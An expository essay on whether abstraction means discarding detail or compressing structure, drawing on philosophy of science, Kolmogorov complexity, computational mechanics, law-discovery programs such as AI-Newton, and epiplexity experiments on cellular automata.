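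Barnes objected in 1992 that this doesn't work for planets. Newton's equations run equally well in both directions, so we can derive today's positions from next year's as easily as next year's from today's. The derivations in each direction are equally numerous and use the same laws, yet we think that the present explains the future and not the reverse. A defender could reply that fundamental physics has no preferred direction, but Kitcher can't easily do so, because he claimed that our ordinary judgments about causes, which do have a direction, come from unification. Description length also fails to identify what causes what, since a code that stores a planet's position and velocity on the last night of the record captures the same regularity and is as short as one that stores them on the first.

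Wilkenfeld (2019) applies the idea to people's minds in *Understanding as Compression*. He argues that one person understands something better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate description. He illustrates this with a fellow student who memorised an entire proof in logic before an exam. If the student had forgotten even one trivial line, he would have been lost. A logician remembers the outline and general methods, and can rebuild the rest.

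An obvious objection to this account is that only usefulness matters and compression adds nothing. Wilkenfeld replies that real understanding lets us deal with new cases. It would be odd to give the same credit to someone who can draw one new conclusion from a theory as to someone who can produce whole new proofs, so the ratio of what we store to what we can generate has to matter. This is a good reply, but it depends on new cases, and a short description of old cases doesn't always help with new ones. Wilkenfeld admits this in a footnote about 22 data points that roughly follow a quadratic curve. A tenth-degree polynomial may describe these points more briefly than the quadratic plus its 22 errors. He accepts that the polynomial would then give more understanding of just those points, while the quadratic gives a better understanding of their place in the wider world. The same is true of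 Kepler's third law and the leaning telescope.

### Programs that search for laws

Wu and Tegmark (2018), in *Toward an AI Physicist for Unsupervised Learning*, built a program that looks for laws in simulated worlds by searching for short descriptions. In a typical world, a ball bounces off the walls and moves through several regions with different forces, such as forces from gravity, a spring or a magnetic field. The program receives only the ball's successive positions and has to work out where the regions are and what law holds in each.

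The program begins with several small neural networks that compete to predict the ball's next position. Training rewards each network mainly for improving where it already does best, so the networks come to specialise in different regions. The program then tries to minimise the total description length of its theories and their prediction errors. Wu and Tegmark used simple formulas for the length of a number. A fraction m/n takes log₂[(1 + |m|)n] bits, so 3/2 takes 3 bits. A decimal such as 1.4999917 takes about 33 bits at their usual precision. If training produces that decimal, the program tries replacing it with 3/2 and keeps the fraction if describing the errors doesn't take more extra bits than the fraction saves.

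In one region, the program at first had a formula full of numbers such as −0.99999994 and 0.00000006. Replacing these with whole numbers reduced the formula from 212.7 bits to 55.6, and the errors became slightly cheaper to store as well. For the horizontal position x, what remained was

x(t+2) = 2x(t+1) − x(t) + 0.010882

The ball's velocity therefore changes by the same amount at every step, as it does under constant gravity. The vertical position follows the same formula with a different constant. Under Wu and Tegmark's rules for counting the bits needed to describe a number, the two constants take up about 50 of the 55.6 bits, and the form of the law takes up only about five.

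The program then compared the formulas of theories with similar description lengths. Where several differed only in their constants, it replaced the constants with adjustable parameters, which produced a single theory of constant acceleration. Like the observer who states the orbit rule once for six planets, the program saved few bits this way but gained a formula it could try in new worlds.

The program solved 92.5% of 40 test worlds. A world counted as solved only if the program got its fractions exactly right and its other constants right to about one part in 10,000. An ordinary neural network with a similar number of parameters solved none. Without stored theories from earlier worlds, the program still solved 90%, so the theories made little difference to its final success, but they made it much faster. On new worlds with only 1% of the data, it took a median of 35 passes through the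 data to reach a modest level of accuracy, compared with 235 without stored theories.

These worlds suited the method because Wu and Tegmark had built them from simple laws. The program did worse on double pendulums, in which one pendulum hangs from another and the motion is chaotic. It solved none of the double-pendulum problems exactly, and its typical prediction error was about the same as the ordinary network's, although it was better at telling the regions apart. Wu and Tegmark suggest that the program's theories were still too complicated to generalise or combine.

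Many other programs use *symbolic regression*, which searches for an equation that fits the data by trying different forms of equation as well as different numbers. According to *AI-Newton* (Fang, Jian and colleagues, 2025), these methods struggle with systems that have many moving parts because the number of possible equations grows very quickly. The equations they find also often hold only for the experiment that supplied the data. Some recent versions narrow the search by using large language models to suggest promising equations.

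AI-Newton is designed to solve both problems by building up a store of concepts. Fang and colleagues ran it on 46 simulated experiments with balls, springs, slopes and orbiting bodies, and added random errors to the measurements. At the start, it was given the objects present and could measure positions and times, but it had no concept of mass or energy. It defined mass, for instance, by how far a ball stretches a spring.

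When a law works in several experiments but fails in a new one, AI-Newton tries to repair it by adding a simple term. It found that the total energy of motion stays constant when balls collide elastically, but not when they are attached to springs. Adding a term for the energy of the stretched spring fixed the law. Adding more terms for gravity eventually led to the general law of conservation of energy. Within 1,200 attempts, AI-Newton found an average of about 90 concepts and 50 general laws, including Newton's second law.

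One of AI-Newton's smaller results resembles Kepler's third law. AI-Newton could also define a ball's mass by how far it stretches a spring (gravitational mass) or by how quickly it oscillates on one (inertial mass). The two definitions gave the same values, so it kept only one, which saves one number per ball in a description of the data. The equality of gravitational and inertial mass is a starting point of Einstein's general theory of relativity.

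Still, AI-Newton rediscovered known laws in data that its designers had generated from those laws. The designers also gave it the categories of "ball" and "spring" and a language of algebra and calculus in which the laws are short. Its success shows that a program can combine separate results into general laws when a suitable language is available, but not that AI-Newton could find a new law or invent the language for one. Both programs had equations built into their design, unlike the general-purpose networks that other researchers have trained on orbits.

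### Why the shortest description is not the last word

No program can calculate the Kolmogorov complexity of every string. If one could, we could use it to write a second program that goes through all strings in order and prints the first one with a complexity of more than a million bits. This second program might be only a few thousand bits long, yet it would print a string that no program under a million bits can print, which is a contradiction.

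We can find shorter and shorter descriptions but can't generally tell whether we have reached the shortest. Ordinary file compressors give only an upper limit on its length, and a limit on running time may keep us from finding even a very short program. When a search fails to find a shorter description, it's hard to know whether the data have no more structure or the search missed it.

The choice of language also affects the result. A program written in one language can run in another if we add a translator, so a string's Kolmogorov complexities in the two languages differ by at most the length of the longer translator, however long the string is. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (2025) proves a similar result for two-part codes, provided that the models can express any computation. A fixed difference hardly matters for very long records, but a translator can easily be thousands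 of bits long, whereas Kepler's third law saved 150 bits. The law would be worth using for two planets in a language that already contains it, but might not be worth using even for fifty in a less convenient language.

Counting a law's adjustable numbers doesn't remove the problem. Grünwald describes an experiment with two laws from psychology that relate the strength of a stimulus, such as a light, to how strong it seems. Fechner's law uses a logarithm and Stevens's law uses a power, but each has two adjustable numbers. Myung, Balasubramanian and Pitt (2000) generated samples of four points from Fechner's law, with random errors, and fitted both laws to them. Stevens's law fitted better 67% of the time, even though Fechner's had produced the data, because a power curve can bend into more shapes. Later versions of the minimum description length principle measure this flexibility directly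 and add it to the description length. This removes much of the arbitrariness when we compare a few well-behaved families of laws, but not when we search among all possible programs.

Finally, a short law may be false. Critics of the principle ask why simple models should be true of a complicated world. Grünwald replies that choosing them is a strategy for learning from limited data, not a claim that the world is simple. With few observations, a complicated model will fit the noise and predict badly, even if the truth is complicated too. The principle allows more complicated models as more data arrive. But choosing a model this way never guarantees that it is true, and what looks like noise under one model may turn out to be structure under another.

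In the 1840s, astronomers found Neptune because the recorded positions of Uranus differed slightly from those Newton's laws predicted. The predictions had left out Neptune's pull. Mercury's orbit also differed from the predictions, by about 43 seconds of arc per century, so some astronomers looked for another unseen planet. There wasn't one, and in 1915 Einstein's new theory of gravity accounted for the difference.

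## Are these two kinds of abstraction or two ends of one scale?

The two senses of abstraction may differ only in how much detail they discard. Temperature discards nearly everything about the atoms in a gas. An orbital law with a list of residuals seems different in kind, because together they preserve every recorded position of a planet exactly. If the residuals are deleted, though, some detail is lost here too. Philosophers argued about a version of this question long before anyone measured descriptions in bits.

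### Concepts that keep their cases

In the account of concepts that comes down from Aristotle's logic, we compare particular things, keep what they share and drop what differs. This takes us from spaniels to dogs and from dogs to animals. The German philosopher Ernst Cassirer attacked this account in *Substance and Function and Einstein's Theory of Relativity* (1923), in a chapter first published in German in 1910. If the account were right, he argued, we would owe our concepts to the mind's "fortunate gift of forgetfulness", because a person who remembered every experience in full would never find two exactly alike and so would never merge them. Each more general concept would also contain less, and the harder we thought about a subject, the further we would get from it.

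Cassirer thought that mathematics showed how to generalise without losing the special cases, and he credited the point to Johann Heinrich Lambert, who had criticised the philosophers of his day in 1771. Lambert's test for a general concept was whether we can deduce the special cases from it. Mathematicians can do this when they make a formula more general, but philosophers who reach a concept by deleting differences can't get the differences back.

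A formula for a family of curves can be more general than the formula for a circle and also contain more. One example is r = p/(1 + e cos θ), where r is the distance from a fixed point, θ is the direction and p sets the size of the curve. If e is 0, the curve is a circle. Values of e between 0 and 1 give ellipses, 1 gives a parabola, and anything larger gives a hyperbola. Planets follow ellipses, and comets that never return follow hyperbolas. Anyone who has this formula can work out the formula for the circle and for each of the other curves.

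Cassirer took a smaller example from the logician Moritz Drobisch. The problem is to find two whole numbers that add up to 25, one divisible by 2 and the other by 3. The answer is 22 − 6z and 6z + 3, where z can be 0, 1, 2 or 3. These values give 22 + 3, 16 + 9, 10 + 15 and 4 + 21, the only solutions in positive numbers. The formula is general because it covers every solution, and deriving it doesn't require discarding any detail about them.

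The nineteenth-century philosopher Hermann Lotze noticed that even everyday concepts keep a general form of the properties that vary between cases. When we form the concept of metal from gold, silver, copper and lead, we leave out gold's yellow and lead's particular density, but we keep the thought that every metal has some colour, some density and some degree of hardness. Cassirer generalised this into the rule that a good concept has variables where the particular cases have fixed properties, so that to leave out a particular colour we have to keep the whole range of colours in mind. One advantage, which he found in the logician Benno Erdmann, is that we need to see a new shade only once to know its place in the range.

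However, a variable covers all the cases without specifying which one we have. To identify one of Drobisch's four pairs, we need the formula and two more bits for the value of z. If we store the formula and z, we can recover the pair, but if we store the same formula without z, we merge the four pairs into one category.

Temperature passes Lambert's test to the same extent. Anyone who knew the temperature of the litre of helium and the laws of mechanics could in principle list every arrangement of the atoms with the right average energy, and the real arrangement would be on the list. Identifying it would take about 5 × 10²⁴ bits, at 32 bits for each of the six numbers that describe an atom. On this view, the gas and the number puzzle differ only in how much information is missing.

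### One curve for both

Kolmogorov, one of the inventors of the complexity measure named after him, gave this idea a precise form in 1974. He proposed treating a model of some data as a set that contains the data. He left only a few lines about it in writing, and Vereshchagin and Vitányi, in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection*, worked out the theory. For a string of bits x and a model budget of α bits, the *structure function* is

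h(α) = the smallest log₂|S| among all sets S that contain x and have K(S) ≤ α

Here |S| is the number of strings in the set, and K(S) is the length of the shortest program that lists them all and then halts. Given the list, log₂|S| bits are enough to specify x's position on it. So the set and the position make up a two-part code, with the set as the model and the position as the residual. The set is also a category, so a learner who keeps S and drops the position has coarse-grained x and can no longer tell it from any other string in S.

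Suppose a string of 1,000 bits is made of pairs of matching bits, such as 00 11 11 00 11 and so on, and a fair coin decided each pair. Suppose also that the pairing rule takes 50 bits to state in our programming language. We can ignore the few extra bits needed to give the string's length and to mark where one part of a description ends.

| Model budget (bits) | Smallest set available | Bits to pick out x | Total |
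|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | All strings of 1,000 bits | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 40 | All strings with the same first 40 bits as x | 960 | 1,000 |
| 50 | All strings made of equal pairs | 500 | 550 |
| 150 | Strings of equal pairs with the same first 100 pairs as x | 400 | 550 |
| 550 | x alone | 0 | 550 |

With fewer than 50 bits, the learner can't describe the rule. It can only copy out the start of the string, and each bit it copies reduces the number of bits needed to pick x out of the set by one. At 50 bits the rule fits, and that number drops to 500. After that, each added bit again reduces it by one, because only coin tosses remain. The learner is now memorising noise, and the sets shrink until one contains only x.

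The total stops falling at 50 bits. The smallest model budget at which the total reaches its lowest value is the string's *sophistication*. (Moshe Koppel, who named the idea, defined it using programs instead of sets.) Sophistication is the length of the minimal sufficient statistic, and it measures how much structure the string has. A string of 1,000 ordinary coin tosses has a Kolmogorov complexity of about 1,000 bits, but its sophistication is close to zero because no set gives a lower total than the set of all strings. The string that repeats 0001 also has a sophistication close to zero, because a very short rule describes it completely. The paired string has a complexity of 550 bits, of which 50 are structure.

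The drop can come at any model budget. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove that, within some obvious limits, any curve that never rises closely approximates the structure function of some string. Some strings have a rule that needs only a small model budget, while others have no worthwhile rule until the budget is nearly as large as the string's complexity. So even if each bit added to the model has so far shortened the rest of the description by just one bit, a learner can't conclude that only noise remains.

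The same sets also work for lossy compression. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of sending a picture of rain through a narrow channel. The sender transmits only the fact that the picture shows rain, and the receiver fills in drops at random. For the paired string, the sender would transmit the 50-bit rule, and the receiver would toss a coin for each pair. The new string would match the original in only about half its positions, but it would almost certainly share every simple property that nearly all paired strings have, so for many purposes it would do just as well.

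This makes a good case for a single scale. Every set on the curve can serve as a category or as a model, and the two uses differ only in whether we keep the position. Vereshchagin and Vitányi's main theorem strengthens the case. They measure how well a set S fits the data x by the gap between log₂|S| and the length in bits of the shortest program that finds x given S. A large gap means that x has some special property that S doesn't capture. They prove that at every model budget the smallest set is also a best-fitting one, apart from small corrections. So a perfect learner with a limited model budget would find the structure even if it tried only to make its categories as narrow as possible.

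But we can't tell from a category's size whether it captures any structure. The set of all paired strings has 2⁵⁰⁰ members, and so does the set of all strings that share their first 500 bits with x, so the two categories are equally fine. The first set takes 50 bits to describe. The second takes about 300, for the pairing rule and the first 250 pairs. Specifying x takes 550 bits in total using the first set and 800 using the second, because the second leaves the rest of the string to be copied out as if it had no pattern. A perfect learner would never choose the second set, but a learner that didn't know the rule easily could. If "finer" means only that a category contains fewer cases, fineness can't measure both kinds of abstraction.

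The curve also looks like a single scale because it describes a single string. Suppose there are 100 strings, all made of equal pairs, and the learner has to find the first 100 pairs of each. The rule takes 50 bits, and the learner needs it only once. The pairs take 100 bits per string, or 10,000 bits in total. The 150-bit budget in the table was therefore the sum of two budgets, either of which can grow while the other stays the same. The 50 bits for the rule belong to the model budget, and the 100 bits for the pairs, which the learner has to find again for each new string, belong to the representation budget.

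The two budgets affect each other. With 100 bits per string, a learner who knows the rule can record the first 200 digits of every string, while a learner who doesn't can record only the first 100. So finding a rule can make a learner's categories finer without increasing the representation budget.

### Forgetting that produces a rule

A description can coarse-grain and compress structurally at the same time. The clearest examples come from *computational mechanics*, a theory of pattern that physicists developed for sequences of events. Shalizi and Crutchfield (1999), in *Computational Mechanics*, start from the problem of predicting a sequence from its past. A learner could carry the entire past around, but they write that "we want to forget as much of the past as possible". Their solution is to treat two pasts as the same if

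P(future | first past) = P(future | second past)

for every possible future. They call the resulting groups *causal states*. If two pasts belong to the same causal state, no future observation will ever depend on which of them really happened, so the learner loses nothing by merging them.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, use a process that produces a sequence of 0s and 1s. After a 1, the next digit is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and after a 0 it is always 1. Only the last digit matters for prediction, so the 17,711 possible pasts of 20 digits fall into two causal states: A, where the last digit was 1, and B, where it was 0. Half of the visits to A lead to B, and B always leads back to A, so the process spends two-thirds of its time in A and one-third in B.

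We can see what is special about this grouping by comparing it with other things a learner might keep. Memory here means the average number of bits needed to record the group.

| What the learner keeps | Number of groups | Memory (bits) | Uncertainty about the next digit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 0 | 0.918 |
| The digit before last | 2 | 0.918 | 0.874 |
| The last digit (the causal states) | 2 | 0.918 | 0.667 |
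| The last 20 digits | 17,711 | 13.6 | 0.667 |

Keeping the second-to-last digit takes exactly as much memory as keeping the last digit and divides the pasts into groups of the same sizes, but it is nearly useless for prediction. Keeping 20 digits takes about fifteen times as much memory as the causal states and predicts no better. Shalizi and Crutchfield prove that, in general, no other grouping of pasts predicts better than the causal states, and any grouping that predicts equally well needs at least as much memory.

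The two states also give instructions for producing the sequence. Start in A and toss a coin. On heads, write 1 and stay in A. On tails, write 0 and go to B. In B, write 1 and go back to A. Following these instructions produces sequences with exactly the statistics of the original process. This works because the current state and the next digit always determine the next state. Grouping by the digit before last gives no such rule. If the digit before last was 1 and the next digit is 1, we can't tell which group the sequence moves to, because that depends on the last digit, which we didn't keep.

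The instructions can reproduce a particular record only with the results of the coin tosses. Each new digit takes one bit in state A and none in state B, so a two-part code for a record of 1,000 digits consists of the short rule and about 667 bits. The causal states are therefore both a coarse-graining of the pasts and the basis of a structural compression of the record.

Finding the right things to forget can be difficult. Barnett and Crutchfield also describe a process in which 1s always come in unbroken runs of even length, separated by 0s. It too has only two causal states, depending on whether the number of 1s so far in the current run is even (including zero) or odd. But a learner who simply dropped old digits would never predict it perfectly. If the last 20 digits were all 1s, the run might have begun 20 digits ago or 21, and only the second guarantees another 1. Keeping more digits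 makes this problem rarer but doesn't remove it. The learner has to remember whether the current run is even or odd so far, which may depend on the distant past, while forgetting almost everything else about the recent digits.

This gives an answer to Cassirer's complaint about forgetfulness. He was right that dropping details at random gives us no understanding. He also pointed out that things are alike only from some point of view, and the traditional account never supplied one. In the information bottleneck, the point of view comes from whatever we want to know about. In computational mechanics, it comes from the future of the sequence, and forgetting everything irrelevant to that future leaves a rule that can generate the sequence. Shalizi and Crutchfield contrast this with Jorge Luis Borges's imaginary Chinese encyclopedia, which has separate classes for stray dogs and for animals that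 belong to the Emperor. Sorting animals this way discards plenty of detail about each one, but we learn nothing about animals from it.

Specialists have disagreed about whether causal states are coarse or fine. In *Understanding and Designing Complex Systems*, Crutchfield, James and colleagues (2014) objected to an early version of Wolpert and colleagues' proposal for choosing a coarse description of a system such as a flock of birds. Wolpert's group had matched causal states with the full, fine-grained state of a system, because the next causal state depends only on the present one, as the next full state usually does. Crutchfield and colleagues replied that causal states group whole histories together, which makes them a coarse-graining by definition. This is only their side of the dispute, but both observations hold for the process that never repeats a 0. Its two states merge thousands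 of pasts, and the next state depends only on the present one.

Crutchfield and colleagues add that a rate-distortion approach also arrives at the causal states when accuracy matters far more than storage. A learner with those priorities who stores no unnecessary bits ends up with two categories for this process, however much memory is available.

Computational mechanics also gives a reason for measuring structure separately from detail, because knowing how random a process is doesn't tell us how much structure it has. Shalizi and Crutchfield measure structure by the memory needed to record the causal state, and they measure randomness separately, although many scientists have treated the two as opposites. Repeated tosses of a fair coin produce one bit of randomness per digit but have only one causal state, which takes no memory to record. A sequence that alternates between 0 and 1 forever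 has no randomness and takes one bit of memory. The process that never repeats a 0 has two-thirds of a bit of randomness per digit and takes 0.918 bits of memory.

### What laws leave out

One objection to separating the two operations is that laws omit detail too. Kepler's ellipse leaves out the colour, mountains and weather of Mars. If a law is also a summary that omits most of the world, perhaps structural compression is only a successful kind of coarse-graining.

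Many philosophers of science use "abstraction" to mean omission. Godfrey-Smith (2006), in *Abstractions, Idealizations, and Evolutionary Biology*, distinguishes it from *idealisation*. A description is abstract if it leaves things out but is still literally true, and idealised if it gives a system features that the system clearly doesn't have. He considers this essentially the same view that Martin Thomson-Jones put forward in 2005. A simple model in population genetics can be both abstract, because it tracks only how common the variants of one gene are, and idealised, because it treats the population as infinite.

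Godfrey-Smith also points out that any description must omit something. This weakens the objection, because something that every description does can't explain why some descriptions are so much shorter than others. A century of recorded positions leaves out the colour of Mars just as the orbital law does, but only the law makes the record shorter. The objection is still partly right, because a code can be lossless only with respect to some record, and somebody has to decide what to record. Every structural compression of the physical world therefore begins with a coarse-graining, even though the saving that follows does not come from that step.

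The distinction between abstraction and idealisation also applies to leaving out the residuals. In the invented record of sightings, each coordinate missed the prediction by one of 32 possible amounts. If an astronomer deletes the list of misses and claims only that each coordinate lay within that range, she has omitted detail but said nothing false. Her claim corresponds to one of Kolmogorov's sets, which contains every table of sightings that would fit within the range. If she claims that every sighting fell exactly on the ellipse, she has said something false, and her description is an idealisation. Godfrey-Smith notes that this last step happens easily in mathematical work, where it is hard to leave friction out of an equation without, in effect, setting it to zero.

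Stuart and Kozlov use "generative abstraction" in a different sense in *Moving Targets and Models of Nothing*, which could cause confusion here. They mean creating a representation that no longer stands for its original subject but for a new one, as in abstract painting. This sense is unrelated to generating cases from a rule.

A different objection starts from coarse-graining. A category is useful only if something about the world makes the dropped details unimportant, so perhaps every good category depends on a law. *Towards a Mathematical Theory of Abstraction* (Millidge, 2021) builds on an argument of this kind by the physicist Edwin Jaynes. If an experiment gives the same result every time, the details the experimenter didn't control can't have mattered to the result, because they almost certainly changed between runs. For example, a litre flask filled with the same amount of helium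 at the same temperature has the same pressure each time, although the atoms are never in the same places twice. If pressure depended on the position of every atom, temperature would be useless for predicting it.

Millidge turns this into a measure of how good a summary is. We take the summary, assume as little as possible about everything else, and calculate the answers to the questions we care about. The further these answers are from the true ones, the more the summary "leaks". Temperature hardly leaks if we want to know the pressure on the wall of the flask, but it leaks completely if we want to know where a particular atom is.

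Jaynes's argument shows that useful coarse-graining depends on a regularity, but the learner doesn't have to know what it is. People used thermometers for about two centuries before James Clerk Maxwell and Ludwig Boltzmann explained temperature in terms of the motion of atoms. They had a good category but no short rule from which to derive it. A learner can also merge cases when there is no regularity to find. For example, we can sort sequences of fair coin tosses by whether they contain more heads than tails, but these categories don't help us predict the next toss.

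Both objections show that the two operations depend on each other in practice, but not that they are the same. A description can be coarse or fine whether or not it captures any structure. In the following table, a description counts as structured if it uses a regularity in the cases to predict them or describe them more briefly.

| | Structured | Unstructured |
|---|---|---|
| **Coarse** | Sorting the pasts of the process that never repeats a 0 by their last digit | Sorting the same pasts by the digit before last |
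| **Fine** | An orbital law, seven starting numbers and a list of residuals | A table of every recorded position |

The two kinds of abstraction overlap in the cell for coarse and structured descriptions, which also includes temperature. Wentworth's molecular simulation of a forest belongs in the same cell as the orbital law.

A larger representation budget can move a learner from the top row to the bottom row without changing its column. If the learner sorts pasts by the second-to-last digit, extra memory would quickly help, because the last digit is the next thing to add. But if it records planetary positions to the nearest degree, extra memory for each position makes its table more precise without giving it a law. An astronomer who replaces the table with the orbital code moves from the right column to the left but stays in the bottom row, because the code reproduces the same positions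 to the same number of digits.

Some discoveries require both discarding detail and finding generative structure. Brahe's precise observations gave Kepler a reason to reject his earlier model of Mars, but Kepler couldn't read the ellipse directly from them. He had to try other curves until he found that an ellipse worked, and ellipses also fit the orbits of planets whose positions Brahe never measured.

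## Does more compute help a learner find deeper structure in principle?

Kepler needed years of hand calculation to find the ellipse in Brahe's records, and a modern computer could do the same work in seconds. Other regularities are too hard for any computer we could build to find, and the clearest examples come from cryptography.

A *pseudorandom generator* is a short program that stretches a small random input, called a seed, into a much longer string that looks random. Suppose a generator turns a 128-bit seed into a million bits. Anyone who has the seed can reproduce the string in a fraction of a second. Someone who has only the string can look for the seed in the obvious way, by trying seeds until one produces the string. There are 2¹²⁸ seeds, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, so a computer that tried a trillion every second would need about 10¹⁹ years to try them all, which is hundreds of millions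 of times the age of the universe. Nobody knows a much faster method for a good generator.

A million-bit string produced by a pseudorandom generator has a Kolmogorov complexity of at most a few thousand bits, enough for the generator's program and the seed. But the string looks like a million coin tosses to a *bounded observer*, a learner whose models must run within a fixed number of steps.

### Structure within a time limit

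In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, published in January 2026, Marc Finzi and colleagues adapt the two-part code to bounded observers. The data are a random variable X, which gives every possible string some probability. A model is a program P that can do two things within T steps: calculate the probability of any given string, and produce random strings with those probabilities. The best model is the one that minimises

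|P| + the average of log₂ 1/P(X)

where |P| is the program's length in bits. The length of the best program is the *epiplexity* of the data, written S_T. The other term is the *time-bounded entropy*, H_T, which is the average number of bits that it takes to specify a string with the help of that program. Epiplexity therefore measures the model in the shortest code, and time-bounded entropy measures the residual.

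It matters here that X is random. If the data were a single known string, a program could just contain the right seed and print the string quickly. With a random seed, the model has to assign probabilities to the outputs of all the seeds, so storing one of them doesn't help. (Adding a time limit directly to sophistication, the measure of structure in a single string, fails because one short program would then serve as the model for every string.)

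For a generator with n bits of output, Finzi and colleagues prove that

H_T > n − 2 − nε and S_T ≤ c + nε

for every observer limited to polynomial time, which means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The constant c is about the length of a program that gives every string the same probability, and ε is the largest advantage that such an observer can have in telling the output from real coin tosses. With a million bits of output and an ε of one in a billion, nε is a thousandth of a bit. The output then has nearly a million bits of time-bounded entropy and almost no epiplexity, although the only real randomness in it is the 128 bits of the seed.

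The theorem describes what happens as seeds get longer, so it guarantees nothing about any particular 128-bit generator. It also assumes that secure generators exist, which nobody has proved, although most of modern cryptography depends on it.

### Why the total falls but the structure can go either way

Raising the time limit can't increase S_T + H_T, because every program that met the old limit also meets the new one. But the two terms don't both have to fall, as two examples with invented program lengths show.

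Suppose the generator's program takes 5,000 bits. An observer with enough time to run it on every seed can calculate the exact probability of any string, so it needs only the program and 128 more bits to describe the generator's output. The total falls from about a million bits to 5,128, while the epiplexity rises from almost nothing to 5,000.

In the other example, the data are a long list of questions and answers. There are 256 possible questions, and each answer takes eight bits. A 300-bit program can calculate any answer, but it needs a million steps. If no quick program is shorter than a table of all the answers, an observer without that much time has to store the table, which takes 2,048 bits.

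| Data | Time limit | Epiplexity (bits) | Time-bounded entropy (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pseudorandom string | Too short to try the seeds | Almost 0 | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000,000 |
| Pseudorandom string | Long enough to try every seed | 5,000 | 128 | 5,128 |
| Answers to known questions | Only long enough to look them up | 2,048 | 0 | 2,048 |
| Answers to known questions | Long enough to calculate them | 300 | 0 | 300 |

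Extra time improves the model in both cases, but the better model is longer in one case and shorter in the other. So epiplexity can't measure how deeply a learner understands. The 300-bit program is surely a deeper account of the answers than the table, yet its epiplexity is lower.

Noguer i Alonso (2026), in *Financial Epiplexity*, applies the idea to investors and also concludes that epiplexity need not grow with compute. He replaces the single limit T with separate budgets for training, evaluation, memory and search, among others. This is useful because the T in the original definition limits only how long a program runs. The definition picks the best program that meets the limit, however long it would take to find. For this reason, *A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) describes epiplexity as a static quantity that measures the available structure, not the resources needed to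 learn it.

*Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) uses "epiplexity" both for the length of the best program and for the mutual information between a learner's internal state and the hidden structure of its environment. In the second sense, the observer with the table and the one with the calculation could have the same epiplexity, because both know all the answers.

### Gliders, or the rule behind them

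The Game of Life, invented by the mathematician John Conway, runs on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a live cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. These are the only rules, yet recognisable objects appear on the grid. Blocks stay still, other patterns blink, and a *glider*, a group of five live cells, moves one square diagonally every four steps.

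Suppose two observers see the starting grid and must predict how it will look many steps later. The one with plenty of time can apply the rule repeatedly. The other lacks the time, so it has to learn what kinds of object there are, how fast each moves and what happens when they collide. It can then predict in one calculation where a glider will be after moving a hundred squares. Finzi and colleagues argue that the observer with less time needs the longer program, and that the list of objects worth knowing grows with the size of the board.

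They turn this into a definition of *emergence*. A system is emergent if both observers can predict one step with programs of about the same length, but the difference in length grows without limit as the number of steps increases. They haven't proved that the Game of Life meets this definition, and they expect a proof to be difficult because a small change to the rule can destroy the objects.

The observer with more time works with single cells and has no use for gliders, much as Wentworth's molecular simulator has no use for trees. It has moved to a more detailed description, which seems to support the claim that more compute means finer concepts, but it has also moved to a more compact law, because the cell-by-cell rule is the shorter one. Gliders also don't have to be coarse. If we know a glider's position, its direction and which of its four shapes it is in, we can redraw all of its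 cells. An observer coarse-grains the grid only if it also ignores something, such as scattered debris or rare collisions.

### The experiment with rule 54

Finzi and colleagues tested the idea on neural networks using *elementary cellular automata*, simpler relatives of the Game of Life. Each is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, and a cell's next value depends only on its current value and those of its two neighbours. There are 256 possible rules, so it takes eight bits to specify one.

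They measured epiplexity by training a "student" network on examples from a series of "teacher" networks. At each training step, they counted the bits by which the teacher's predictions differed from the student's. These bits are enough to repeat the student's training exactly, so their sum is the length of a description of the finished network. *Requential Coding* (2026), which presents this method in detail, estimates that measuring this length takes about 2.33 times the arithmetic of ordinary training when teacher and student have the same design. The time limit covers repeating the student's training and then running the trained network, but not the researchers' trials of other settings.

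In the first experiment, the networks saw a row of 64 cells and had to predict it 48 steps later. Under rule 15, each cell takes the opposite of its left neighbour's value, so after 48 steps the row has only shifted 48 places. The networks learned this quickly, and both the epiplexity and the time-bounded entropy were low. They couldn't predict the row under rule 30 at all, and it had high entropy and almost no epiplexity. Rule 54 produced moderate entropy and high epiplexity, because the networks kept finding more to learn. Yet all three rules are equally short. Under rule 54, for example, a cell flips if at least one of its neighbours is 1.

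The second experiment used rule 54 over 64 steps. Some networks predicted the final row directly, while others worked towards it in 2, 4, 8 or 16 stages, predicting rows in between. As the compute budget grew, the direct networks gave shorter total descriptions and their epiplexity rose, which suggests that they were learning about more kinds of moving pattern. Above a certain budget, the 16-stage networks suddenly did better, and both their total description length and their epiplexity dropped sharply. Finzi and colleagues think these networks had probably learned to apply the simple rule. Using 2, 4 or 8 stages brought no advantage. With 16 stages, each jump covers four steps, so a cell's new value depends on only nine cells, compared with 17 for the eight-stage networks.

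This is good evidence that a learner's best model can get longer and then much shorter as its budget grows. It is weaker evidence about the effect of limited time alone. An ordinary program can apply the rule 64 times to 64 cells with 4,096 updates, and even the smallest network in the experiment does far more arithmetic than that for each row. By the formal definition, then, the short program was within the budget all along. The direct networks' design probably held them back, since they had at most 32 layers to carry out 64 successive steps. The researchers also helped the 16-stage networks by training them on the rows in between, so more compute made that route worthwhile but did not lead the networks to find it.

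Finzi and colleagues regard the drop as an exception and expect more compute to reveal more structure in natural data such as text. They derive this from assumptions that usually hold in practice, for example that larger networks learn more from each example and that each doubling of size or data helps less than the last. Published formulas for how a language model's error falls with size and data then imply that epiplexity grows roughly as T^0.19 while compute is scarce, so ten times as much compute would raise it by about 55%. For a fixed amount of data, epiplexity eventually levels off. With their figures for language, the limit for a trillion *tokens* (words or pieces of words) is about 90 billion bits, or some 3% of the total description.

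These formulas describe smooth curves, so they cannot represent a sudden switch to a shorter rule. We can use them to predict what will happen if networks keep learning as they do now, but not to determine whether a much simpler description of text exists. Finzi and colleagues accept that one might exist. A program that simulated the basic laws of physics could perhaps produce all natural data, but it would need more computation than any real observer could carry out.

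Mathematics may be similar. *From Entropy to Epiplexity (Interestingness Part 2)*, a blog post by kothasuhas, considers all the theorems that a computer can check in Lean, a language for writing formal proofs. A short program could find them by checking every possible string of symbols. A learner with limited time would probably do better with a longer program that stored the most reusable pieces of mathematics. On this view, much of what mathematicians know is shortcuts through a system whose rules are short, although nobody has measured this.

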